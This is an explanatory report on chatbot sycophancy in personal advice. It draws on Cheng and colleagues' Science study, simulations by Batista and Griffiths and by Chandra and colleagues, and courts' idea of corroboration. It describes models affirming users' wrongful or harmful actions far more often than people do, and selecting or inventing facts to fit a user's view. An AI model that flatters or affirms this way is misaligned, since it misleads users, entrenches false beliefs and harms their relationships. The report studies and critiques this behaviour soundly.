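# Why people may treat a chatbot's agreement as corroboration of their account

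## What chatbot affirmation is and how often people receive it

Many people now consult chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about their private lives. A user describes a quarrel, a decision or a grievance and asks what to make of it, and the answer is often favourable. The user may then treat the answer as an outside opinion that backs up their story, although it is usually based only on what they have just told the chatbot. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran experiments to test how much weight people give such agreement as evidence, which is a separate question from how much it deserves.

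Many people discuss personal matters with chatbots. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they talk to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations", and nearly half of single adults under 30 had asked one for relationship advice. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found that 38% of regular users ask chatbots about relationships, according to Darik News' *ИИ вместо терапевт*, a Bulgarian summary of a report in The Independent.

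*ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, a September 2025 article by Maggie Harrison Dupré for the technology news site Futurism, describes a recording of two married women arguing in a moving car with their two small children in the back. The driver told ChatGPT her complaints about the marriage aloud and asked it to analyse them as if "a million therapists" were going to weigh in. ChatGPT answered aloud that most marriage therapists would probably find the behaviour she described unfair and emotionally harmful. It also called her wife's request not to fight in front of the children "avoidance through boundaries". The driver murmured "that's right" and "see?" as she listened. Her wife told Dupré that this happened regularly, and always within earshot.

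That "see?" presents the answer as proof, as though someone else had looked at the marriage and reached the driver's conclusion. Other reports are similar. In *What ChatGPT Gets Wrong About Therapy* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, a clinical psychologist recalls a husband who hurried into a couples session and handed over a printout in which ChatGPT backed his version of an argument. These accounts don't show how common the practice is. Harrison Dupré's sources are anonymous, most are in the middle of divorces, and they blame the chatbot. She grants that some of the marriages may have been bad and the chatbot's advice sound.

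### What a reply can agree with

"ChatGPT agreed with me" can mean several things. The reply may acknowledge the user's feelings, for example by calling a week of arguments exhausting. Therapists call this validation, and it doesn't imply agreement about who did what. The reply may also accept the user's account (their own description of events) as fact. It may endorse what the user did or how they interpreted the situation, which this report calls affirmation. It may also praise the user as a person.

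These usually appear together. Cheng and colleagues quote a reply from Claude to someone who had grown close to a younger colleague with a pregnant girlfriend. Claude acknowledged the user's "pain and confusion" and said the decision to create distance was honourable and showed integrity. A human respondent had told the same person that it sounded bad because it was bad.

In the car, ChatGPT had only the driver's complaints to go on. It judged who was in the wrong given that description, and its wording made this condition clear by referring to the responses the driver had "described". The "see?" left the condition out. Such a verdict can be reasonable without supporting the description it rests on, because the chatbot could not check whether the wife had behaved that way.

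### Sycophancy and where it comes from

Researchers use the word sycophancy for the tendency of a large language model (the system that generates a chatbot's text) to agree with, flatter or affirm users more than is warranted. Early studies measured it with factual claims, for example by checking whether a model agreed with a user who said that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues study a wider form, which they call social sycophancy, where the model affirms the user's actions, perspective and self-image. A model can affirm a user in this way while contradicting their literal statement, as when a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them.

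Social sycophancy is hard to spot in a single conversation because looking up a fact can't settle who was right in a dispute like the one about the birthday party. The driver's wife may have behaved badly, in which case the chatbot's verdict against her was fair. Excessive agreement shows only when somebody compares the model's answers across many cases with an independent standard.

The usual explanation for this tendency is training. After a model is trained on large amounts of text, its developers collect people's reactions to its replies, either by asking raters which of two answers is better or by counting the approval that users give. A second program is trained to predict these reactions, and the developers adjust the model until its replies score well. An answer may score well because people found it right or because they found it pleasant to read, and the score does not separate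 the two. If people tend to prefer being told they were right (participants in the Science study did rate affirming replies as better in quality), the adjustment will favour affirmation even if nobody asked for it. Cheng and colleagues think this has "likely already" happened, and add that developers have little commercial reason to correct it, since people return to a model that affirms them. They infer this from users' preferences and did not train a model to test it.

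The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after users complained of its flattery. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the company conceded that some versions had been "overly flattering or agreeable". The problem predates that update. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Cheng and colleagues tested, affirmed users about as readily as most of the other models in their study.

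### How often models affirm users

In their first study, the researchers gave eleven models three sets of text. The first set held 3,027 open questions seeking personal advice. The second held 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The third held 6,560 statements that mention a potentially harmful act, such as lying about having posted some documents. For the advice questions and the harmful statements, GPT-4o judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed the user's action.

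On the advice questions people endorsed the action 39% of the time. The paper reports that models did so "48% higher", and its summary, which combines the advice questions with the Reddit posts, says "49% more often than humans". Scientific American passed this on as "49 percent more likely". Taken literally, 49% more than 39% would be about 58%. The models in fact averaged about 87%. The figures are differences in percentage points, as the paper's own chart confirms by labelling each bar with its distance from the 39% baseline. In relative terms the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. (On the Reddit posts the human rate was zero, so a relative increase would have no meaning there.)

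Both percentages leave out most of the replies. The judge sorted replies into explicit endorsement, explicit non-endorsement, implicit endorsement and neutral, but human checkers could not reliably tell the last two apart. The researchers therefore dropped those two and calculated the rate from the explicit categories alone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the raw counts in the preprint of the same title, so readers can also calculate shares of all replies.

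| Source of the reply | Endorsed, of advice replies taking a clear side | Endorsed, of all advice replies | Disapproved, of all advice replies | Endorsed, of clear replies to harmful statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 39% | 12% | 19% | no figure |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 19% | 2% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 79% | 18% | 5% | 29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80% | 28% | 7% | 25% |
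| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 40% | 2% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 94% | 28% | 2% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 26% | 3% | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 28% | 3% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90% | 25% | 3% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 11% | 3% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 12% | 3% | 22% |

Explicit endorsement is less common when counted this way. The models gave it in about a quarter of their advice replies on average, compared with an eighth for humans, and two of the smaller models gave it no more often than humans did. The gap in disapproval is much wider. Humans plainly told the advice-seeker that they were wrong, or should not do what they planned, in about one reply in five, compared with about one in thirty for the models. A large part of the difference between chatbots and human advisers in these data is therefore that chatbots criticize less often.

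Most of the human answers in the study were highly rated Reddit comments, and a few came from professional advice columnists. Strangers on a forum have no friendship to protect, so they can be blunt. A sister or a close colleague might well affirm more often than 39% of the time, but the study didn't measure this. It shows that chatbots affirm users more often than a public forum does, but not that they do so more often than the people a user would otherwise have asked.

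On the r/AmITheAsshole posts, the models judged the poster not guilty in 51% of cases when they could answer only with the forum's abbreviation for guilty or not guilty, and in 56% when they could write freely. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", while the human reply pointed out that parks don't provide bins because they expect visitors to take their rubbish home.

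The human rate on this set is zero because of how the posts were selected, so it doesn't measure how lenient people are in general. The 51% alone can't separate partiality from poor judgement, since random guessing between two possible answers would clear half the posters. Separating them would also require the rate at which the same models wrongly condemn posters whom the community had cleared. The models' judgement may also be unsteady. Scientific American mentions a study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which changes of pronoun or tone in such posts could flip a model's advice.

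The affirmation rate for the harmful statements averaged 47%, and the models differed most on these, from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. The statements were single sentences taken from longer Reddit posts, so the models judged them without their context. GPT-5's rate of 57% is based on only 502 replies, because 92% of its answers took no explicit side.

A reply can also favour the user without saying they are right. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives the example of a user who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend to be unemployed. The model called the behaviour "unconventional" and traced it to a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Stanford reports that the models rarely wrote that the user was "right" and tended to use neutral, academic phrasing like this. The count may have excluded many such replies as implicit,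 in which case the explicit rates would underestimate how often chatbots affirm users.

All these rates come from tests run between March and August 2025 on models available that year or earlier. They do not apply to the models of late 2026, which may have higher or lower rates. Small changes can affect the tendency. For example, the Stanford team found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. A developer could therefore lower the rate, or raise it just as easily with an update.

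Evidence from real conversations is more limited. In a later part of the study, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed either to side with them or to disapprove. Cheng and colleagues then gave about 800 of these conversations, turn by turn, to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5. Both models endorsed the participants about as often as the chatbot instructed to side with them. This is a useful check because the participants had a stake in the conflicts and the two models weren't told which side to take. However, the earlier turns included the experimental chatbot's replies, which may have influenced the models' responses.

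The Washington Post reviewed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations and found nearly 17,500 replies that opened with some form of "yes" or "correct", almost ten times as many as opened with "no" or "wrong". Commonplace's *Break up with Your AI Therapist*, an opinion piece hostile to AI therapy, quotes the count. It measures affirmation only roughly, since a "yes" may answer a factual question or a request for help, and a reply can side with a user without using the word. The length of a conversation may also matter. Most of the prevalence tests used a single message, but the wife in the car described a habit, and Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University told Scientific American that in her own research sycophancy tends to get worse the longer a person talks with a model.

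## What a chatbot's agreement is worth as evidence

The driver who murmured "see?" was treating ChatGPT's answer as a second opinion on her marriage. A second opinion supports a story only if it comes from someone other than the storyteller and would probably have been different if the story were false. Criminal courts developed the requirement for an outside source long ago, and probability theory provides a way to measure how much an answer depends on the truth.

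### What courts mean by corroboration

In *R v Baskerville*, an English case of 1916, Lord Reading defined corroboration as independent evidence that links or tends to link the accused to the crime. The Supreme Court of Canada applied the same test in *Leo Paul Hubin and His Majesty the King* (1927), and so did courts in Singapore and Malaysia, according to *“Corroboration” Re-Examined* (1988), a note in the Malaya Law Review. Some judges thought that an independent witness also had to be unbiased. *“Corroboration” Re-Examined* prefers a simpler reading, in which evidence is independent if it comes from a source other than the witness being corroborated.

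On that reading, a user's brother who saw the quarrel can corroborate the user's account, even though he is biased. A neutral stranger who knows only what the user told them can't, and neither can a chatbot, however neutral it may be, because it too has only the user's account.

Lord Hewart explained in *R v Whitehead* (1929) why a girl could not corroborate her own complaint. If she could, he said, she could obtain "twenty-five corroborations" just by telling it twenty-five times. A chatbot's summary of what the user has just typed is likewise a repetition of the user's own account, even if it is better worded.

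Support for a side detail doesn't count either. In an older case, *R v Everest*, Mr Justice Darling imagined an accomplice who says that the stolen pig was black and was taken on a Wednesday. A witness who confirms both details gives no evidence that the prisoner took the pig. Chatbots can easily provide this kind of support. A chatbot may correctly explain that some people go silent during arguments to punish a partner, but that doesn't show whether the user's partner did so.

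Courts used to demand corroboration, or warn juries about its absence, when women and children reported sexual offences. *Reference by His Majesty’s Advocate against CLB* (2023), a ruling by Scotland's highest criminal court, the High Court of Justiciary, describes some of the old judgments as resting on the "false notion" that such witnesses are less credible than adult men. Scotland still requires corroboration for any conviction. The court found that England and Wales, Canada, New Zealand, Australia, South Africa and Ireland no longer have an absolute requirement. A person's own account is evidence, sometimes very good evidence, and a user may be telling a chatbot the exact truth. The only part of the corroboration rule that applies here is that repeating an account adds no support for it.

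The Scottish judges also decided that some things a complainer says or shows can corroborate her account. If another person sees her in distress shortly after an alleged rape, her distress and what she says in that state count as corroboration, because the witness has observed something the event itself may have caused. An account she gives later, after time to reflect, normally doesn't count. A user who describes last week's argument to a chatbot is giving that later kind of account, and the chatbot can't observe any effects of the argument.

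The High Court of Justiciary also quotes a South African judgment, *S v Gentle* (2005), whose test is close to a statistician's. Under that test, corroborating evidence has to make the complainant's version more likely, and the accused's less likely, on the points they dispute.

### Putting a number on agreement

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds:

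*odds after the reply = odds before the reply × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting this reply if the claim is true, divided by the chance of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief where it was, so someone who starts at even odds, a belief of 50%, stays there. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more the reply supports the claim.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his partner ignored him for a week, and it replies that this was unfair. The chatbot would have received the same description if he had misremembered or invented this, so its reply is equally likely whether or not she ignored him. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the reply doesn't support the claim that she did. Its sympathetic tone doesn't change this, and neither does the chatbot's general competence, because even a very good judge of relationships would have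 only the description to judge by.

In practice the ratio can move slightly away from 1. A chatbot might detect a problem in the story, such as two dates that don't fit or something a landlord could not lawfully have done. If it would have pointed out such a problem, the lack of an objection is weak evidence that the story has none. A user can also paste in the couple's messages, which gives the chatbot something besides the user's word, although the user chooses which messages to paste.

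A verdict on someone's conduct is different, because they may know what they did but not whether it was wrong. An adviser who hears an honest account can help them decide, as long as the adviser would find wrongdoing in some accounts and not in others.

Suppose a user thinks they are equally likely to have been in the right or in the wrong. If they were in the wrong, the chance that a chatbot clears them is 51%, the rate Cheng and colleagues measured on their Reddit posts. If they were in the right, the chance is 90%, which is purely an assumption. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90 / 0.51, or about 1.8. The chatbot's agreement changes the odds from 1 to 1 to about 1.8 to 1, so the user's belief that they were in the right should rise from 50% to about 64%.

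Suppose instead that the user thinks the chatbot is a frank adviser who would tell only 10% of wrongdoers that they were right. The ratio is then 0.90 / 0.10, or 9, and the user's belief rises to 90%. The reply is the same and the arithmetic is correct. The extra 26 points come from underestimating how often the chatbot tells wrongdoers that they were right.

The table varies the other assumptions, but in each case the starting belief is 50% and the chatbot has to take one side or the other.

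| Assumption | Cleared if in the wrong | Cleared if in the right | Ratio | Belief after being cleared | Belief after being condemned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 51% | 90% | 1.8 | 64% | 17% |
| User imagines a frank adviser | 10% | 90% | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| Chatbot never condemns the innocent | 51% | 100% | 2.0 | 66% | 0% |
| Chatbot often condemns the innocent | 51% | 70% | 1.4 | 58% | 38% |
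| Half of wrongdoers tell a flattering story | about 70% | 90% | 1.3 | 56% | 25% |

The assumed 90% has little effect on the value of agreement. Even if a chatbot sided with every user who was in the right, siding with 51% of those in the wrong would limit the ratio to 1.96 and belief to about 66%. The assumption has more effect on the value of criticism. In the original example, a reply that sides against the user should lower their belief from 50% to 17%, a drop of 33 points, compared with the 14 points gained from agreement. Disapproval is therefore worth taking seriously if chatbots rarely condemn people who have behaved well.

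The 51% figure is also imperfect, because Reddit may have condemned some posters unfairly. Suppose one condemned poster in ten had really behaved well, and the models cleared 90% of those. The rate for posters who were truly in the wrong would then be nearer 47%, and the ratio about 1.9, which hardly changes the result. In some quarrels, everyone is at fault, or no one is, and it doesn't make sense to assign a probability to one person being "in the right".

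How the posts were selected matters more. Reddit's readers judged these people to be in the wrong from their own accounts, so each account included enough detail to show that its writer was at fault. Many people who have behaved badly will leave out such details or won't have noticed them. A chatbot that reads an account without them will presumably clear its writer about as often as it clears people who did nothing wrong. If half of the users in the wrong write such accounts, the chance that the chatbot clears a user in the wrong rises to about 70%. The ratio then falls to 1.3, and the user's belief should reach only 56%, as in the last row of the table.

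### Agreeing witnesses and repeated answers

People gain confidence when several witnesses agree, and often they should. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes the philosopher C. I. Lewis's 1946 explanation of why. Suppose several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. Any one of them might be lying, but liars could choose from so many false stories that it would be a remarkable coincidence if they all chose the same one. Their agreement is much easier to explain if they are telling the truth.

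A chatbot's agreement with a user involves no such coincidence, because the user supplied the story and the chatbot didn't have to pick it out of thousands. It is as if one person had drawn the white marble and handed it to the next.

Philosophers define the independence that Lewis needed to mean that, once we know whether the claim is true, one witness's report doesn't change the probability of the other's. If this condition holds, the witnesses' likelihood ratios multiply. Two independent advisers with ratios of about 1.8 each would have a combined ratio of 3.1, which would raise a belief from 50% to 76%. Five would raise it to about 94%.

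Lewis held that agreement between independent reports supports a claim only if each report has some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour disagreed, and argued in 1985 that enough agreement among independent witnesses would establish their story even if none of them had any credibility to begin with. Michael Huemer and then Erik Olsson showed that Lewis was right on the standard definition of independence. Huemer later questioned that definition, but most philosophers still use it. In odds form, Olsson's proof is that a report with no credibility has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying any number of 1s gives 1. So if a chatbot's reply carries no information about whether the partner went silent for a week, getting a hundred such replies doesn't add any.

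A story's coherence is no substitute for credible sources. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence can rank sets of reports by their probability in every case, even if the reports are independent and equally reliable. For some pairs of sets, which one is more probable depends on how reliable the witnesses are. A chatbot may turn a rambling grievance into an orderly narrative in which everybody's motives make sense, which can make the account easier to believe without making it any more likely to be true.

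People who doubt a chatbot's verdict may ask it again. The second answer comes from the same model reading the same account, so if the model leaned towards the user the first time, it will probably do so again, whatever the user did. Suppose that the second answer repeats the first nine times out of ten, and that otherwise the model judges afresh. In the example, the model approves 51% of the time when the user is in the wrong and 90% when the user is in the right. After one approval, the chance of a second is then 95% for a user in the wrong and 99% for a user in the right. A second approval is therefore 1.04 times as likely if the user is in the right, and it raises the probability that they are from 64% to 65%. A second approval from an independent adviser with the same error rates would have raised it to 76%.

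The nine in ten figure is invented, and the real degree of repetition will vary between models and cases. Where a model's answers change from one attempt to the next, asking several times averages out the chance variation and shows more clearly how the model tends to respond to that account, but it can't correct a tendency that all the answers share. A different company's chatbot may have different faults, but it would be given the same account, and all eleven models that Cheng and colleagues tested sided with advice-seekers more readily than people did.

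Agreement is weaker evidence when the user keeps asking until the chatbot says yes. Even if every answer were independent, a user in the wrong would get at least one approval in three attempts 88% of the time, while a user in the right would get one 99.9% of the time. The ratio for eventual agreement is therefore 1.1, lower than for approval on the first attempt.

A more informative test would be for the user to describe the same quarrel from the other person's side, as fairly as they can, and see whether the chatbot now backs the other person. If it backs whoever is giving the account, its approval of the user is very weak evidence.

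### When the examples follow the user's guess

A chatbot that agrees with whoever is speaking can also give each speaker reasons for their view. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) give the example of asking whether films are getting longer, or asking whether they are getting shorter. Either question is likely to get an affirming response. The paper examines what would happen to a perfectly rational person who treated such responses as new evidence about the world.

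The imaginary user has seen some initial evidence and assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses. The user picks one at random according to those probabilities, so a hypothesis with a 70% probability is picked 70% of the time, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores the guess and returns an example from the real world. Over many rounds, the user's belief settles on the hypothesis that best fits reality. A sycophantic chatbot returns an example that would be likely if the guess were right. The user doesn't know this and updates by Bayes' rule as though the example had come from the world.

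Batista and Griffiths prove that on average the second kind of conversation leads nowhere. If *h* stands for a hypothesis, *d₀* for the initial evidence and *d₁* for the chatbot's example, then:

*average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)*

The average covers all the guesses users might make and all the examples they might receive. It doesn't change because the chatbot produces examples in exactly the proportions that users' existing beliefs lead them to expect. Each user's confidence still changes, however. Suppose the initial evidence makes everyone 70% confident of rule X and 30% confident of rule Y. After enough rounds, about 70% of users will be almost certain of X and about 30% will be almost certain of Y, whichever rule is true.

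This result depends on the user mistakenly believing that the examples come from the world. It doesn't require wishful thinking or a preference for agreeable evidence, so it can also apply to people who think of themselves as open-minded. It also depends on the chatbot inventing or choosing every example to suit the user's guess, whereas real chatbots will sometimes return examples that don't fit.

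The researchers then ran an experiment with 557 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. It used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people think of something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated how likely it was to be right from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

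All participants were looking for the same rule, but the researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences. They told one group's chatbot to offer sequences that fit the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12 for "increases by two". They told another group's chatbot to offer sequences that broke the guess but obeyed the true rule, such as 2-8-14. A third group received even numbers from a random list, regardless of their guesses. Two more groups talked to GPT-5.1 with no instructions about choosing sequences, though in one of these groups the researchers told it to be enthusiastic and make the participant feel intelligent.

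| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| No instructions, enthusiastic tone | 11.8% | – |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who received random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who talked to ordinary GPT-5.1. Results with the ordinary chatbot were close to those with the chatbot told to fit its sequences to the person's guess, which suggests that the ordinary one did this without being asked. All the sequences in the instructed groups followed the rule. The participants went wrong because they saw too few examples that their guess could not explain.

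Ordinary GPT-5.1 raised confidence by only about five points. Most of the gap in confidence between the groups comes from the steep fall among people given random sequences, who mainly learned that their guess was wrong. Seven in ten of them still hadn't found the rule by the end. More people also dropped out of that group before the final rating (16%, against 2% where the sequences fitted the guess), which may have affected the comparison. The fivefold difference came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers hadn't planned in advance, but it is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The planned comparison, between sequences that fitted the guess and sequences that broke it, did not show a reliable difference in discovery (8.4% against 14.1%).

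Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that their task, a five-minute number puzzle, is abstract and low in stakes. Unlike a quarrel between partners, it has a rule that everyone can check and that the chatbot has access to. If someone describes their partner as controlling, the nearest equivalent to a convenient sequence would be a list of signs of a controlling partner. Each item might be accurate and match the description, but a list of signs that the couple were merely exhausted might have matched it equally well. Experiments on real disputes are needed to measure how much people's confidence rises in such a case.

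### When the user knows about sycophancy

The user in that model did not know that the chatbot was choosing its examples. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ask whether knowing this would help. They used a computer simulation, with no human participants, to try to explain why some people came out of long chatbot conversations convinced of something outlandish, such as having made a great mathematical discovery.

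The simulated user is unsure which of two statements is true, for instance whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts by giving each a 50% probability. In each round she voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot privately draws two facts about the world. Each fact is weak evidence, with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. In an impartial reply, the chatbot reports one of the two facts at random. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make it up. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all, simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false statement.

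One supporting reply raises her confidence from 50% to 60%, which makes her more likely to voice the same opinion in the next round and have the chatbot support it again. If she takes every reply as impartial, twelve more replies on one side than the other are enough to bring her to 99%. With a fully impartial chatbot, she hardly ever became sure of the false statement. She became sure of it significantly more often when the chatbot was sycophantic in only 10% of its replies. At 100%, she ended up deluded half the time, because whichever opinion she voiced first tended to grow stronger. A chatbot that made up facts at random, without regard to her opinion, did less damage at every setting.

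Forbidding the chatbot to make things up reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which of two facts to report. Suppose vaccines are safe and the user has just said that they are dangerous. An impartial chatbot would report a fact that supports her view 40% of the time. A sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of its two facts supports her view, which is 64% of the time. She therefore drifts towards the wrong belief even though every reply is true.

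Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it is sycophantic. She estimates that rate from the conversation while also revising her belief about vaccines. This user fared far better. When the chatbot could make things up, she still became sure of the false statement more often than with an impartial chatbot if 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic. From 60% upwards, her rate of false certainty declined because such frequent agreement made the sycophancy easier to detect. Sycophancy was harder for her to detect when the chatbot reported only true facts, and her rate of false certainty stayed above the impartial baseline from 20% sycophancy upwards.

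The remaining danger to her is easy to overstate. When a person who reasons correctly and has the right model of the chatbot is 99% sure, she will be right about 99 times in 100. So, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible, she can be 99% sure and wrong in at most about one conversation in a hundred. Chandra and colleagues describe some of the remaining increases as small. They argue that small increases matter when a product has a billion users, which is a fair point about public health, but an individual who really does allow for sycophancy has less reason to worry.

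Of the two simulated users, the informed one fully understands the chatbot's method and recalculates after every reply. A person who has only read a warning that chatbots can be sycophantic knows much less. The simulated chatbot is each user's only source of information, so a friend who disagrees, or a look at the medical literature, never interrupts the spiral. The chatbot has access to facts about vaccines, which is why its impartial replies can lead a user to the truth.

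A chatbot that hears about a quarrel has only the user's account to draw on, so even an impartial one can't report what actually happened. The closest case in the simulation is the chatbot that is sycophantic in every reply, so its replies carry no information about the world. The informed user eventually works this out, stops giving weight to the replies, and on average stays close to the 50% she started at.

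## Whether affirmation makes people surer of their account

Real people may be less careful than the informed user in that simulation. Cheng and colleagues tested how affirmation affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States, reported in the same *Science* article as their counts of how often chatbots affirm users. They preregistered all three experiments, which means they recorded their planned analyses in advance.

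### Imagined conflicts and real ones

In studies 2a (804 participants) and 2b (801), people read one of four dilemmas adapted from r/AmITheAsshole and imagined that they had posted it. In one dilemma, a man tells his parents and then his siblings at a family Christmas that his wife is pregnant, although his brother's wife has just had a miscarriage. His sister-in-law finds out and can't stop crying. Reddit users had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had cleared them. The researchers used GPT-4o's own replies as the affirming ones and had the model argue the Reddit users' side in the same style for the disapproving ones.

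Each participant read one reply, without knowing what Reddit had decided, and wrote a message to the other person in the story. Then they rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged these three answers to measure willingness to repair the relationship.

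The 800 people in study 3 each talked about a conflict of their own. The researchers first asked recruits whether they had experienced something very similar to one of four situations, such as going to an ex's art show without telling a partner, or leaving a sibling off a party's guest list. The researchers chose low-stakes situations in which either side could have a case. About half of the recruits had experienced nothing very similar and were screened out.

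The others talked to GPT-4o for eight turns. Hidden instructions told it to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Both versions of the instructions, printed in Cheng and colleagues' preprint, also told the model to be polite and to acknowledge the user's feelings where appropriate. Participants in either group could therefore have their feelings validated, but only one group had their actions affirmed.

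In all three studies, affirmed participants felt more in the right than criticised participants did. The published increases are about 62% in study 2a, 43% in study 2b and 25% in study 3. Affirmed participants were also less willing to repair, by about 28%, 21% and 10%. These percentages depend on the scale starting at 1. If the same seven answers had been numbered from 0 to 6, the 62% would have been 89%. The groups' averages are easier to interpret, and dividing each published difference by its percentage gives approximate values for them.

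| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Study 2a, imagined | Study 2b, imagined | Study 3, own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the right, after disapproval | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| In the right, after affirmation | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Willing to repair, after disapproval | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Willing to repair, after affirmation | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

Affirmed participants rated themselves about 5.2 out of 7 in every study. The effect was smaller in study 3 because people criticised by the chatbot over their own conflict still rated themselves slightly above the midpoint of 4, whereas those criticised over an imagined conflict fell below it. People who lived through a conflict have more reason to resist being told they were wrong than people who only imagine one, and they also know things that the chatbot doesn't. The conflicts also differed, since Reddit users had condemned the posters in the vignettes,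 while the researchers had picked ambiguous situations for the live chat. Even in the live chat, the difference was 1.04 points on the seven-point scale, which is large for one short conversation.

The messages to the other person showed a similar pattern. Three quarters of criticised participants apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of affirmed ones. This analysis was exploratory, and the instructions were to write a message "explaining why you are in the right or in the wrong", so many people may have repeated the verdict they had just read. Nobody sent the messages, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone in study 3 later reconciled with the other person.

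Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they had behaved rightly, not whether events had happened as they described them. The second question couldn't arise in the vignettes, because participants knew only what the story told them. In the live chat, someone could have become surer that they were right to skip an invitation without becoming surer that their sister had been rude first. So the experiments don't show whether a chatbot's agreement makes people more confident in the facts of their account.

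They also don't show that people counted the reply as an outside opinion. Affirmation could make people feel more right by supplying arguments, improving their mood, or keeping their attention on their own side. In an exploratory analysis of the live chats, the affirming chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, while the disapproving one mentioned it much more often. Someone who has spent eight turns hearing about their own reasons may feel more justified even if they don't see the chatbot as an authority.

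### Tone, source and objectivity

Study 2a also varied the tone of the replies. Half of the participants read replies in the casual, intimate style of a close friend, and the other half read neutral, machine-like ones. Tone didn't significantly affect how right people felt or how willing they were to repair things, and it didn't significantly change the effect of affirmation on either. Affirmation from a chatbot may therefore be about as persuasive in neutral language as in warm language.

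In study 2b, everyone read the machine-like replies, but the researchers told half of the participants that another person had written them. Those told this rated the replies 0.64 points higher in quality and trusted the writer more, especially the writer's integrity (1.09 points). Yet the label had no significant effect on participants' judgements of the conflict, or on how much affirmation changed those judgements, though an experiment of this size could have missed a modest difference. The study still shows that affirmation can make people feel more in the right when they think it comes from a human, so a belief in the neutrality of machines can't be the whole explanation.

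Participants in study 2b also rated how objective the responder was. The gap between affirmed and criticised participants was wider among those who rated it more objective, both for feeling in the right (interaction coefficient 0.72) and for willingness to repair (−0.52). Cheng and colleagues conclude that perceived objectivity amplifies the effects of sycophancy. One would expect this if people give extra weight to agreement from someone who seems neutral.

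However, the researchers measured perceived objectivity and didn't assign it. Participants may have called a reply's author objective because they found the reply convincing. People who generally trust advice may also be more inclined both to follow it and to think it fair. And since the comparison group received criticism, the gap may be wider partly because criticism has more force when it seems objective. A proper test would randomly vary how objective the same affirming reply looks to participants. The source label comes closest to this, if people do think machines are more objective than humans, and it didn't change participants' judgements.

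In the *Science* article, the researchers also write that participants "frequently" described affirming models as objective, fair or honest. Stanford University (2026) adds that participants described both kinds of AI as objective at the same rate, and suggests that they could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. For the preprint, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o search participants' written reflections for any mention of the AI being objective or unbiased. It found such mentions in only 7% of reflections on the affirming AI and 8% of those on the disapproving AI. Participants volunteered these remarks, so the others may or may not have thought the same, as the researchers acknowledge. Similar rates of such an uncommon remark are weak evidence that users in general can't detect sycophancy.

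Some participants clearly did mistake one-sided support for neutrality. One called the AI's answers "sympathetic" and described them as "helpful guidance free from bias".

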